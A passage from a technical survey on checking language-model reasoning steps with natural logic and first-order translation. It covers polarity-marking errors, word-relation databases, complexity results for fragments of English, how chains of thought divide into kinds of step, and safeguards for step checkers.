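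When a reasoning system used only certified translations, every answer it gave was right, but it abstained on some problems, and most of the test sentences came from datasets with simple, regular wording. FOL-Proof can also help a model correct a rejected formula. The share of successful repairs rose from 4.8% to 22.8% with feedback on the error, and to 62.6% when the model was given the grammar's closest formula, though much of the translation then arguably comes from the grammar.

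A certified translation can still have the wrong meaning. Take the step "Every student read a book, so there is a book that every student read". If the model translates the premise to mean that all the students read the same book, FOL-Proof will certify the formula and the solver will prove the step, although most people would take the premise to mean that each student read some book, possibly a different one. A stricter checker would accept a step only if it follows on every reading of its premises.

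FOL-Proof also requires trusting a parse, which translation seemed to avoid. But the parse provides a second check on the translation. A mistranslation passes only if it matches one of the grammar's readings, and a language model and a hand-written grammar are unlikely to make the same mistake often.

### What each approach has to trust

Both approaches use sound rules, so a wrong acceptance has to come from an input. The inputs differ:

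| What the checker needs | Natural logic | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the sentence | A parse | A formula that the language model writes |
| Words like "only" and "or" | One rule per word, written in advance | The model's choice in each sentence |
| Word meanings | A relation for each pair of phrases | A suitable choice of symbols, and extra formulas to connect them |
| Links between premise and conclusion | An alignment, which matches their phrases | The same symbol for the same idea throughout |

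Alignment errors are less dangerous than errors in the parse, the word relations or the stored rules. If each edit is labelled correctly, a badly chosen sequence of edits can make a natural-logic checker miss a proof, but not accept an invalid one. The checker's precision therefore depends mainly on the other three components.

Those inputs are easier to inspect than a formula. A reader with no training in logic can judge whether "vicious" is narrower than "evil", but has to know the notation to see that a formula for "only" has the implication backwards. Errors in stored rules are also easier to fix permanently. If a natural-logic prover has the wrong rule for "only", it will make the same mistake in every such sentence until someone corrects the rule, whereas a language model may translate "only" correctly many times and then reverse it.

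Translation into first-order logic can check a wider range of steps. VeriCoT's solver could compare ages and combine a birth year with a general rule, and the monotonicity calculus can do neither. Natural logic is better suited to steps that depend on the relation between two phrases, such as "northern China" and "southern China", because it takes that relation as an input instead of relying on a language model to add the right formula.

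None of this shows that avoiding translation reduces error. On the benchmark of labelled steps, LINC was more precise on LLaMa3's FOLIO chains than VANESSA with a language model, but less precise than VANESSA's symbolic mode. So avoiding a full translation improved precision only when the checker also lost most of its recall. VANESSA is also not a natural-logic prover, and current models may translate better than the one LINC used in that test. LangPro's high precision was measured on short descriptions of scenes, which would also be easy to translate. Until someone runs natural-logic and translation-based checkers on the same steps, the case for natural logic rests on how easy its inputs are to inspect.

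## Reasoning that natural logic cannot check

Translation into first-order logic covers more steps than natural logic does, but many reasonable steps are beyond both. MacCartney and Manning's method, which turns one sentence into another by a chain of edits, can check none of the steps below without some addition:

| Kind of inference | Example step | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Several premises | Every owl was tagged; Hoot is an owl; so Hoot was tagged | A richer natural-logic prover |
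| De Morgan's laws for quantifiers | Not every owl was tagged, so some owl was not tagged | A richer natural-logic prover |
| Proof by cases | Every owl was tagged or ringed; all tagged owls and all ringed owls are on the list; so every owl is on the list | First-order logic, or a tableau |
| Temporary assumption | Suppose Hoot was tagged. Then a tag would be missing. None is, so Hoot was not tagged | First-order logic, with a record of what depends on the assumption |
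| Relations among individuals | Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben than Cleo, so Ann is taller than Cleo | First-order logic |
| Equations | 2x + 5 = 10, so x = 2.5 | A computer algebra program |
| Generalization with exceptions | Birds fly; Tweety is a bird; so Tweety flies | A logic of defaults |
| Best explanation | The lawn is wet, so it rained | A comparison with other explanations |
| Probability | 90% of the owls were tagged, so Hoot probably was | A calculation with stated assumptions |
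| Analogy | The mute lowered the violin's pitch, so it will lower the cello's | A judgement about which similarities matter |

### Several premises and de Morgan's laws

A chain of edits starts from one sentence, so it cannot use a second sentence as a premise. MacCartney and Manning mention a partial remedy, which is to store the second premise as a relation between words. If the program records "man" as narrower than "mortal", it can get from "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal" with a single replacement.

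The remedy also works for a three-premise argument in Pratt-Hartmann's *Semantic Complexity in Natural Language* (2015): every artist is a beekeeper, some artist is a carpenter, and no carpenter is a dentist, so some beekeeper is not a dentist. We can store the first premise as "artist" being narrower than "beekeeper", and the third as "carpenter" being narrower than "non-dentist". Because "some" is upward in both positions, we can make both replacements in "Some artist is a carpenter", which gives "Some beekeeper is a non-dentist".

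The form of the stored relation matters because a program that records only that carpenters and dentists exclude each other has to insert "not" and replace "carpenter" with "dentist" as separate edits. Under "some", each edit produces the cover relation, and joining two cover relations gives an indeterminate result. The remedy also does not help with a premise such as "The north gate or the south gate was open", which does not relate two terms. LangPro does not need the remedy because its tableaux combine premises directly.

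By de Morgan's laws for quantifiers, "not every" means the same as "some … not". The natural sequence of edits loses this:

| Edit | New sentence | After projection | Joined so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | Every owl was tagged | negation | negation |
| Replace "every" with "some" | Some owl was tagged | forward entailment | cover |
| Insert "not" | Some owl was not tagged | cover | unknown |

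Storing the two phrasings as equivalent would assume the law instead of proving it. A tableau can prove it, as LangPro does in the example about birds that do not fly. So both gaps come from the method of editing sentences, and natural logic in a wider sense can close them.

### Steps that need first-order logic or arithmetic

Pratt-Hartmann's next argument has only two premises but is harder. Some artist admires no beekeeper, and every beekeeper admires some artist, so some artist is not a beekeeper. The proof starts with an artist a who admires no beekeeper. If a is not a beekeeper, the conclusion is true. If a is a beekeeper, then a admires some artist b, and b cannot be a beekeeper because a admires none. A different artist makes the conclusion true in each case, so replacing words in a premise does not lead to it.

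A tableau can handle cases within a single step, since each branch is a case. A step checker has difficulty when a model spreads such an argument over several steps, starting with "Suppose Hoot was tagged". Every step that uses this supposition is ungrounded, so a strict checker rejects them all. If the checker stores the supposition as an ordinary premise, later steps can use it as though it were established. Standard proof systems for first-order logic track which lines depend on each assumption. When an assumption leads to a contradiction, they allow the conclusion that it is false, and this conclusion no longer depends on the assumption. A step checker would need to track assumptions in the same way, whichever logic it uses for the individual steps.

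Relations among several individuals require a way to keep track of who is who. In another of Pratt-Hartmann's examples, every artist despises some bureaucrat, and every bureaucrat admires every artist who despises him. It follows that every artist despises some bureaucrat who admires him. A formula expresses the conclusion with two variables:

∀x (Artist(x) → ∃y (Bureaucrat(y) ∧ Despises(x, y) ∧ Admires(y, x)))

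Polarity marks show which words can be replaced, but they do not record that the person despised and the person admiring are the same.

Reasoning about counts is even harder to check. Suppose more than 12 artists are beekeepers, at most 3 beekeepers are carpenters, and at most 4 dentists are not carpenters. Then more than 5 artists are not dentists. Of any 13 artists who keep bees, at least 10 are not carpenters, and at most 4 of those 10 are dentists, so at least 6 are not dentists. First-order logic can express "at most 2" by stating that among any three such things, two are the same. But these formulas grow quickly as the number increases, so a solver with built-in arithmetic is more practical.

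### Reasoning that is not deductive

"Birds fly" is a generic, a generalization that allows exceptions. If a checker reads it as "Every bird flies", it will accept "Penguins fly", because the noun after "every" can be replaced with a more specific one. Reading it as "Most birds fly" blocks that inference but also gets the meaning wrong. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) point out in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* that "Canadians are right-handed" is false even though most Canadians are. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although only female ducks do.

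We can reasonably conclude from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. In deduction, by contrast, adding a premise cannot make a valid step invalid. Logicians call reasoning that lacks this property non-monotonic, which is a different use of the word from the monotonicity of "every". A checker for non-monotonic steps would have to look beyond the premises a step cites, because a sentence anywhere else in the text might describe an exception.

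Researchers have worked on logics for default reasoning since around 1980, and some of their principles are widely accepted. One is that more specific information overrides more general information, so what we know about penguins overrides what we know about birds. When two defaults conflict and neither is more specific, neither conclusion follows. If Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, we can't tell whether Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. A program could apply such principles mechanically, but passing its check would show only that a conclusion is reasonable given everything known so far.

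The checker would also need labels showing which steps are meant as defaults, and models may be poor at supplying them. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked 28 models from 2024 and earlier whether it "deductively" follows from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" that Chuck is cute. The right answer is no, but the models averaged only 25% accuracy on questions of this form. When the premise began with "all", making yes the right answer, they averaged 75%. Many models apparently answered yes to both. Most of the stronger models did worse when asked for a chain of thought, and some of the faulty chains treated exceptions as counterexamples to the generic. Current models would probably do better, but these results are a reason not to rely on a model's own labels.

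Inference to the best explanation has no comparable set of rules. The wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain if the neighbours own a sprinkler, and nothing in the sentence "The lawn is wet" shows whether they do. *AbductionBench* (2026) scores such reasoning on measures such as what share of the evidence the chain uses and whether it works from the evidence to an explanation or guesses one and then justifies it. These measures could help a reader find careless reasoning, but a chain could do well on all of them and still reach a false conclusion.

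A further fact can also undo a conclusion about probability, even though probabilities follow exact laws. If 90% of the owls were tagged, the probability that a randomly chosen owl was tagged is 0.9. But Hoot may not be a random owl. If Hoot is a chick and the rangers tag only adults, the 90% figure is irrelevant. An analogy depends even more on background knowledge, because someone has to judge whether a cello resembles a violin in the respects that matter for the mute.

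### Sentences whose meaning is not settled

Some steps are hard to check because the sentence has to be interpreted before any rule can apply to it:

| Source of the difficulty | Example | Question to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis | Ann fed her owl, and so did Beth | Did Beth feed Ann's owl or her own? |
| Pronouns | Every artist who admires a beekeeper hates every carpenter who despises him | Does "him" mean the artist or the beekeeper? |
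| Tense | The mayor was a teacher in 2010 | The present mayor, or the mayor at that time? |
| Modality | Ann may leave at noon | Is she allowed to leave, or is it possible that she will? |
| Presupposition | Ann managed to open the door | Was it hard to open? |

A more powerful logic does not resolve these ambiguities. Pratt-Hartmann gives an exact first-order formula for each reading of the sentence about the carpenters, and a solver could work with either, but something else has to choose between them. For pronouns, he considers two solutions. One is an artificial rule that a pronoun always refers to the nearest noun phrase that grammar permits. Distance is measured in the parse tree, so "him" means the artist here, although "beekeeper" is closer in the sentence. The other is for the writer to number the nouns and pronouns to show which belong together. A language model could do this when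 it writes a step.

The last row shows a gap in the edit method itself. MacCartney and Manning note that "He managed to escape" presupposes that escaping was hard, but their method treats the sentence as equivalent to "He escaped". A checker that uses this method would accept "The door was open and he escaped, so he managed to escape".

### The price of covering more English

Adding rules until a calculus covers most of English might close the deductive gaps, but Pratt-Hartmann's results show that deciding entailment can become much harder as coverage grows. He defines a series of fragments of English, each consisting of the sentences that a small grammar generates. For each fragment, he asks how hard it is to decide whether a list of sentences can all be true together. A program that can decide this can also decide entailment, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when they cannot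 all be true together with its negation. A tableau tests entailment in the same way.

| What the fragment contains | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Every", "some", "no" and "is a" | Every artist is a beekeeper | Polynomial time |
| The same, with verbs that take an object | Some artist admires no beekeeper | Polynomial time |
| The first fragment, with relative clauses | Every artist who is not a beekeeper is a carpenter | NP-complete |
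| The first fragment, with numbers | More than 12 artists are beekeepers | NP-complete |
| Verbs with objects, and relative clauses | Every artist who some beekeeper admires is a carpenter | Exponential time |
| The same, with numbered pronouns | Every artist₁ hates every carpenter who despises him₁ | Undecidable |

A polynomial-time problem stays manageable as the input grows. For NP-complete problems, every known method needs exponential time in the worst case. The fragment marked "exponential time" provably has no polynomial-time method. For an undecidable fragment, no program can give the right answer in every case.

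The first fragment is easy because sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper" act like arrows from one noun to another. To prove that every artist is a dentist, a computer looks for a path of arrows from "artist" to "dentist", which it can do quickly. Relative clauses make proofs harder because they can express "or". For example, "Every element which is not an artist is a beekeeper" means that every element is an artist or a beekeeper. Each such "or" can split a proof into two cases, so 20 of them can produce about a million combinations.

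Sentences with numbered pronouns can describe an infinite grid. Pratt-Hartmann uses sentences such as "Every vertex aiches some vertex", where the invented verb links each point to its neighbour on the right. A similar verb links points vertically, and sentences with pronouns ensure that going right and then up leads to the same point as going up and then right. No algorithm can always decide whether coloured tiles can fill such a grid under given matching rules, so entailment in this fragment is undecidable too.

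Kruckman and Moss (2018), in *Exploring the Landscape of Relational Syllogistic Logics*, study how this cost rises in smaller steps. In their smallest language, every sentence has the form "all x are y", where x and y are either nouns or phrases such as "feeds all owls". Three rules are enough:

1. All x are x.
2. If all x are y and all y are z, then all x are z.
3. If all x are y, then everyone who feeds all y feeds all x. (The same holds for any other verb.)

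For example, the third rule leads from "All owls are birds" to "Everyone who feeds all birds feeds all owls". This is another form of antitone replacement from the monotonicity calculus. The rules are sound and complete, and a program can decide entailment in polynomial time because a proof only needs phrases from a limited list that the program can compute from the problem. The program applies the rules to every sentence it can build from that list until nothing new appears.

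With sentences of the form "some x are y" added, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time, but the three rules no longer suffice. One way to complete them is to allow proof by cases. If we instead add phrases such as "feeds some owl", deciding entailment becomes co-NP-complete, which is as hard as an NP-complete problem. The following argument shows where the extra work comes from:

- Every guard feeds every owl.
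- Whoever feeds some owl is tired.
- Whoever watches every owl is tired.
- So every guard is tired.

If there are owls, each guard feeds one and so is tired. If there are none, each guard trivially watches every owl and so is tired. In a longer problem, each noun that might apply to nothing can double the number of cases. MacCartney and Manning avoid this split by assuming that nouns apply to something, but that assumption is not always safe. Kruckman and Moss's largest language also has complements such as "non-owl". Deciding entailment in it takes exponential time, and its proof system needs variables for individuals, much like first-order logic.

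A calculus that covers a construction as ordinary as the relative clause therefore cannot be both complete and fast in every case, unless P = NP. Pratt-Hartmann reports that no finite list of syllogism-like rules is complete for verbs with objects, although a finite list suffices for proof by contradiction, where the rules only have to derive a contradiction from the premises and the negated conclusion. For numbers, no finite list suffices even with proof by contradiction.

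These results concern the worst case as problems grow, but the steps of a chain of thought are short. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped how the steps in 1,260 chains of thought depend on one another, and found that a step has on average between 1.3 and 2.0 links from earlier ones. An exponential-time method can still finish quickly on problems of that size, so it makes sense for a step checker to give up guaranteed speed before giving up support for relative clauses or numbers.

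### How much of a chain of thought is deductive

Even a checker that covered all deductive reasoning would leave much of a chain of thought unchecked. The chains of thought of current reasoning models include plans, recalled facts, calculations, revisions and restarts. Several studies have classified parts of such text by function, usually using a language model to label them.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) classified the sentences in solutions to mathematics problems into eight categories. Calculations made up 32.7% of the sentences, recalled facts 20.1%, plans 15.5%, and expressions of doubt, including restarts, 14.0%. No category is specifically for logical inference in words.

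Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, used categories from research on how people solve mathematics problems. They labelled 410,991 sentences from 15 models. The figures below are shares of the text, measured in tokens, for the seven open reasoning models whose full chains of thought they could read:

| Category | Typical content | Share of the text |
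|---|---|---|
| Implement | Carrying out calculations | 34–38% |
| Analyze | Recalling theory, introducing symbols, working out the structure of the problem | 25–31% |
| Explore | Trying out ideas | 9–14% |
| Verify | Checking earlier work | 9–12% |
| Plan | Deciding what to do next | 4–8% |
| Read, Monitor and Answer | Restating the problem, tracking progress, giving the answer | 8–12% |

Most deductive steps written in words presumably fall under "Analyze", which also includes recalled theory. These deductive steps therefore probably make up less than a third of the chains, perhaps much less, though some of the checking may also be deductive.

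Other studies use broader categories, so their higher figures do not contradict this estimate. Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also called *ReasoningFlow*, annotated 30 chains on mathematics and science by hand. They found that 41.0% of the links between passages ran from a premise to a conclusion, but they counted simplifying an equation and generalizing from examples as reasoning. The "Deduce" label in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) also covers both mathematical operations and logical inferences.

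The parts that are not deductive need different treatment. A plan is neither true nor false, so a checker should skip it. A recalled fact needs evidence, which a fact-checking system like ProoFVer could look for in an encyclopedia. A calculation can be checked with a calculator. Guesses are harder. *OMEGA* (2025) quotes a model suggesting that "maybe the problem is from a source where the answer is 14". This may be a good guess, but nothing in the problem supports it.

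Temporary assumptions are rare but not negligible. In the roughly 247,700 steps of the 2026 *ReasoningFlow* data, Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 of working through cases. They also found that 79.6% of the reasoning models' faulty steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. A checker that reports every invalid step would therefore produce many irrelevant warnings. A better checker would start from the answer and check only the steps that lead to it.

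These proportions come mostly from mathematics and science. Lee and colleagues found that the structure of a chain depends more on the subject than on the model, and that chains about debatable questions tend to list arguments one after another. A chain that applies written rules, as in tax law, may well contain a larger share of deductive steps.

### Making models write in a checkable language

One way to deal with such mixed chains of thought is to change how models write them. The VeryTrace format of Zhong and colleagues labels each step as a computation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion, and requires every deduction to follow a pattern from a fixed library. VeryTrace rewrites existing reasoning, but a model could also use this format from the start. A checker could then use the labels to choose a tool for each step.

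Pratt-Hartmann's fragments offer a choice of restricted languages for the deductions. With a small grammar and numbered pronouns, a program could parse every sentence unambiguously, and readers without training in logic could still understand it. But the easiest fragments cannot express enough. Without relative clauses, a model reasoning about owls that arrived after May could invent the noun "late-owl", but it could not state "every owl that arrived after May is a late-owl", because that sentence needs a relative clause. A useful language would have to include relative clauses and probably numbers, so some long problems will take too long to solve.

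Restricting the language also brings back a form of translation, because the model has to rephrase ordinary sentences in the restricted language. It could still reverse "Only members can vote" by writing "Every member is a voter", although this mistake would be easier to spot than the same mistake in a formula.

A more serious problem is that the format might prevent the model from correcting itself. Lee and colleagues found that a reasoning model stopped to check a recent step about 19 times per chain. When it explicitly corrected a step, 64% of the original statements were right, compared with 84% of the replacements. A format that doesn't allow "Wait, that's wrong" could remove many of these corrections and make the answers worse.

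It therefore seems better to let a model think freely and then write its final argument in the restricted language. Models already separate exploration from their final answers to some extent. Li, Fan and colleagues classified less than 1% of the text as exploring in the answers that o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash show to users, compared with 9–14% in the full chains of the open models. The final argument would be shorter and much easier to check, but the check would not cover the free thinking that came before it.

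## How errors in parsing, word meaning and wording change the verdict

Even if a model writes its final argument in short, clear sentences and the calculus covers every step, a wrong polarity mark or a wrong relation between words can change the verdict. Some input errors make the checker reject a valid step, others make it accept an invalid one, and a few can do either.

### One parsing error, two wrong verdicts

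Take the sentence "The market is not impossible to navigate". The labels should come out as follows:

- The whole sentence has the label +.
- "Not" is downward, so "impossible to navigate" gets −.
- "Impossible" is also downward, so "navigate" gets − times −, which is +.

A broader term can therefore replace "navigate", but a narrower one can't. A checker with these labels accepts "The market is not impossible to navigate alone, so it is not impossible to navigate". It rejects "The market is not impossible to navigate, so it is not impossible to navigate blindfolded".

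The program ccg2mono, which MonaLog uses to mark polarity, gives every word in this sentence the label −. In *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees*, Chen and Gao (2021) attribute this to a parsing mistake. Because "navigate" is labeled −, the checker now rejects the valid step about navigating alone and accepts the invalid one about the blindfold.

### How accurate the polarity marks are

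Hu and Moss developed the method behind ccg2mono in *Polarity Computations in Flexible Categorial Grammar* (2018). The program automates van Benthem's labelling procedure, using a trained parser and a hand-written list of words such as "every" and "without". In *An Automatic Monotonicity Annotation Tool Based on CCG Trees* (2020), they tested the program on 55 sentences they had written to cover a range of constructions. The parser got 11 wrong.

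Chen and Gao's own program, Udep2Mono, which NeuralLog uses, starts from a different kind of parse that links each word to the word it depends on. Parsers of this kind have more training data and tend to be more accurate. Chen and Gao compared both programs, and a polarity marker based on NatLog, on 56 sentences from Hu and Moss's test set:

| Program | Words with the right mark | Sentences with every mark right | Words that need · but got + or − |
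|---|---|---|---|
| NatLog | 69.9% | 28.0% | 86% |
| ccg2mono | 76.0% | 44.6% | 26% |
| Udep2Mono | 96.5% | 87.5% | 14% |

The last column counts only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, determiners and numbers, and shows the errors that are most dangerous for a checker. A program that writes · where + or − is correct only blocks some safe replacements, but one that writes + or − where · is correct permits unsafe ones. NatLog, for example, treats "the" like "some", so it would allow the step from "The rabbit escaped" to "The animal escaped", even if "the animal" in that text is a fox. The test sentences are few and all written by hand, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the programs would do on a chain of thought.

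All three programs have trouble with numbers. In the reference answer for "A dog ate 2 rotten biscuits", "2" means exactly two, but Udep2Mono treats it as at least two and therefore allows a smaller number. A checker would then accept "A dog ate 1 rotten biscuit", which is false if the writer means exactly one. A parser can't determine which meaning is intended because both have the same grammar.

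Experts don't always agree on the right marks either. In one test sentence, about a dog who ate two rotten biscuits, Hu and Moss print − on "two", "rotten" and "biscuits", while Chen and Gao's paper has · on "two" and + on the other two words. Udep2Mono marks the noun after "few" as ·, but other researchers treat it as downward. Suppose there are 1,000 dogs, and only the ten poodles barked. Then few dogs barked. Whether few poodles barked depends on whether "few" means a small number or a small proportion, since ten is a small number but all the poodles barked. A cautious checker should therefore use · for the noun after "few".

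### Word relations that a database gets wrong or lacks

A checker can also get the polarity right but use the wrong word relation. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) used WordNet to generate about 36,000 training problems on monotonicity for *HELP*. One starts from "If there's no water, there's no whisky". "If" and "no" each reverse the polarity of "water", and the two reversals cancel, so a broader term can replace it. The program chose "facility", which gives "If there's no facility, there's no whisky". The error presumably came from WordNet's sense of "water" as a water supply.

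Yanaka and colleagues read 500 of the generated pairs and found 146 unnatural. One contained the sentence "You have no driving happening", because WordNet lists an experience as a kind of happening. An unnatural sentence need not make an inference invalid, but the same confusion of word senses can. These confusions occurred even though people had checked the WordNet senses supplied with many of the source sentences.

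Sometimes context narrows a word's meaning without any sign in the sentence. In "Ann doesn't drink", "drink" normally means "drink alcohol", so it doesn't follow that Ann doesn't drink water. A checker would accept that inference anyway, because "drink water" is narrower than "drink" and "doesn't" is downward, which means a term in its scope can be replaced with a narrower one.

Databases also lack many relations that proofs need. Chen and Gao (2023) explain in *Monotonicity Reasoning in the Age of Neural Foundation Models* that they had to write relations for quantifiers and prepositions by hand when they built NeuralLog. Their list includes the chain each ≤ most ≤ many ≤ several ≤ some. Relations written by hand can be wrong, and the link from "most" to "many" is doubtful.

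### Neural networks and downward inferences

A neural network can supply missing relations, but if it reads whole sentences it also has to get the direction of the inference right. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues built the MED test to measure how well networks do this (*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, 2019). For most of the problems, crowd workers made one phrase in a sentence more specific, and the calculus then determined whether the new sentence followed from the old one. Most of the other problems came from linguistics publications.

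After training on MultiNLI, a large general NLI dataset, BERT answered 82.7% of the upward problems correctly but only 22.8% of the downward ones. Guessing would have given about 50%, so BERT must have learned something that works in one direction and fails in the other. It seems to have learned that a shorter sentence follows from a longer one, since the results reverse in problems with "or". "Every man sang" entails the longer sentence "Every man sang or danced", and BERT got only 4.2% of such upward problems right. In downward problems with "or", the valid conclusion is usually the shorter sentence, and BERT got 80.4% right. For example, "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold" entails "Not many campers have caught a cold".

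MultiNLI gave BERT few examples from which to learn anything else, since Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward problems among its roughly 392,000 training examples. Adding the HELP problems to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on downward problems to 70.3%, but lowered it on upward problems to 76.0%. BERT had not simply learned the rule, because its accuracy on the downward problems with "or" fell by half, to 40.6%.

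Larger models did not solve the problem at first. In 2023, Chen and Gao tested GPT-3.5 on a set that combined MED with other monotonicity problems. It got 56.9% right without examples and 58.7% with sixteen, where guessing would give 50%. But a result from 2023 is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

### Believable conclusions

More recent evidence comes from syllogisms, many of which are simple monotonicity inferences. SemEval, a yearly series of tests for language software, asked teams in a 2026 competition to judge whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of whether their conclusions are true. In one training example, reworded here more simply, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but does not follow.

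A system shows a content effect if it accepts this argument because the conclusion is plausible. SemEval measures the effect by comparing accuracy on groups of arguments that differ in validity or in whether the conclusion is plausible. A system that uses only logical form should do equally well on all of them.

Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tested Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. Its direct answers on the English arguments were 98.4% accurate, with a content effect of about 2 percentage points. It wrongly accepted two arguments with plausible conclusions and wrongly rejected two others whose wording included phrases such as "a number of". The errors could vary between runs. So a recent model can judge short syllogisms very well, but this doesn't show that it would do equally well on the nested reversals in MED.

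Smaller models are even more vulnerable. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* reports a strong content effect in Qwen 3 4B, which has about four billion parameters. The paper also warns that the competition's ranking can penalize accurate systems too harshly. For example, Gemini's direct answers scored only 45.7 on the combined measure, while a perfect system scored 100.

Muhamad and colleagues got a perfect score by having Gemini rewrite each argument with letters, as in "All A are B", and a fixed program look up the form in a table of valid syllogisms. The letters hide the subject matter, so the program cannot favour a believable conclusion. In an early comparison, they got 98.95% accuracy with this near-English form and 96.85% with first-order formulas. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also got a perfect score on the English task, with a table of the 24 classically valid forms.

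The rewriting can still fail. In a harder task with irrelevant sentences and twelve languages, the best version of the system was 90.6% accurate, compared with 87.0% for Gemini alone. Sometimes Gemini chose an irrelevant sentence as a premise, and the program then correctly judged the rewritten argument valid even though the original was not.

A natural-logic prover can have a content effect too. To test the argument about canines, a tableau prover like LangPro would assume that some c is a canine but not a mammal. If the prover uses WordNet, which lists canines as mammals, that assumption is already a contradiction, so the prover would accept the argument without using either premise. Its word relations include knowledge about kinds of things, but not facts about individuals such as Djokovic.

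This may be harmless when the relation is true, because the conclusion is then true as well. But a reader who wants to know whether the stated premises support the conclusion gets the wrong answer. The checker can detect this by running the prover again without the premises. If the prover still proves the conclusion, the checker should report that the premises were not needed.

### The same meaning in different words

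A checker should give the same verdict on sentences that mean the same thing, but small changes in wording can affect its inputs. According to Chen and Gao, ccg2mono wrongly marks "dogs" with · in "all of the dogs". If ccg2mono handled "all the dogs" correctly, a checker that relies on it would accept the step from "All the dogs in the yard barked" to "All the poodles in the yard barked" but reject the same step worded with "all of the", an error that only lowers recall.

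A small change in wording can also change the correct verdict. "Few dogs barked loudly" does not entail "Few dogs barked", but "A few dogs barked loudly" does entail "A few dogs barked". BERT gave the same answers as before when Yanaka and colleagues replaced "few" with "a few" in problems it had got wrong. A hand-written rule can distinguish the two expressions every time if the parser recognizes "a few" as one unit.

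Programs that match words exactly can fail on plurals. One version of Muhamad and colleagues' system treated the Italian words for "plant" and "plants" as different terms, so it could not connect the premises. A verdict can also change when extra evidence is added, as happened with ProoFVer, or when the same sentence is translated into first-order logic a second time.

### Do people agree on what follows?

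People often disagree about entailment, although the correct verdict has been taken as given so far. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, studied 3,113 NLI problems, each labelled by 100 people. In one problem, the premise is that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. For this problem, 25 people chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction.

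Choi found that people disagree slightly more when a hypothesis contains words such as "not", "few", "most" or "only". Dividing the hypotheses by monotonicity explained between 3.3% and 3.6% of the variation in disagreement. This small difference is uncertain because the program that classified the hypotheses made errors. For example, in "People hiding in bushes to scare little children", it treated "little" as downward, as though it meant "not much". The problems also came from a set that researchers had chosen for low agreement, so the result may not hold for ordinary NLI problems.

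In a smaller set of 498 problems, Choi found no clear difference in the kinds of explanation people gave for their labels. Most disagreement therefore seems to come from something other than monotonicity, such as background knowledge or different readings of a sentence. A checker could mark every polarity correctly and still give verdicts that many readers dispute.

But Choi's result does not show that people follow the calculus, because they could all agree on an answer that contradicts it. More direct evidence comes from the construction of MED, for which three crowd workers judged each of 15,339 pairs. All three agreed with the calculus on 21.9% of the pairs, and none did on 23.8%. Some of these conflicts may reflect errors in the polarity marks, which ccg2mono supplied, and workers could also reject a sentence as unnatural. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat either the software's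 labels or untrained judgements as the truth.

Yanaka and colleagues kept only pairs on which all three workers agreed with the calculus, so a high score on MED mostly reflects performance on uncontested cases. Some of the labels are still doubtful. For example, MED marks "He approached the boy reading a magazine" as entailing "He approached the boy reading a book". This label probably arose because a worker offered "magazine" as a more specific word for "book" and the researchers later swapped the sentences to create a second problem.

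A checker of deductive steps should judge whether the conclusion follows once the meaning is fixed. The step "I saw a dog, so I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes" is valid, although people may hesitate over it because nobody would normally say it. If people disagree about what a premise means, the problem is more serious, and the checker should show which reading it used.

### Safeguards

Different errors call for different safeguards:

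| Error | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The parse loses a reversal | Can reject valid steps and accept invalid ones | Accept a step only if it follows on every plausible parse |
| · in place of + or − | Rejects valid steps | Improve the parser and the list of marked words |
| + or − in place of · | Accepts invalid steps | Use · by default for numbers and disputed words |
| Missing word relation | Rejects valid steps | Let a neural network suggest relations for a reader to confirm |
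| Relation from the wrong sense of a word | Accepts invalid steps | Fix the sense from the context and show the relation in the proof |
| Stored knowledge proves the conclusion by itself | Accepts steps whose premises do no work | Run the prover again without the premises |
| Unfamiliar wording | Rejects valid steps | Rewrite the step in a standard form |
| Rewriting changes a premise | Can accept invalid steps | Compare the rewritten sentences with the originals |

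Allowing a replacement only where two polarity markers agree can catch errors, but it works better if the markers make different mistakes. ccg2mono and Udep2Mono would be a poor pair, because in Chen and Gao's test Udep2Mono correctly marked every word that ccg2mono did. Requiring them to agree would block replacements at the 20.5% of words that only Udep2Mono marked correctly, and could catch at most the 3.5% that Udep2Mono got wrong.

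If the checker accepts a step when any of several rewordings passes, it will accept some valid steps it would otherwise reject, but each rewording is another chance to introduce an error. If each of five rewordings has an independent 2% chance of making an invalid step pass, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. Requiring all five to pass would make a wrong acceptance very unlikely, but one awkward rewording could then block a valid step. The stricter rule is the better choice for steps that nobody will read.

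## Whether a valid written step shows how the model reached its answer

When the checker correctly accepts a step, we know that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the model's answer depended on the step or whether anything inside the network resembled the written inference.

### Three claims about one step

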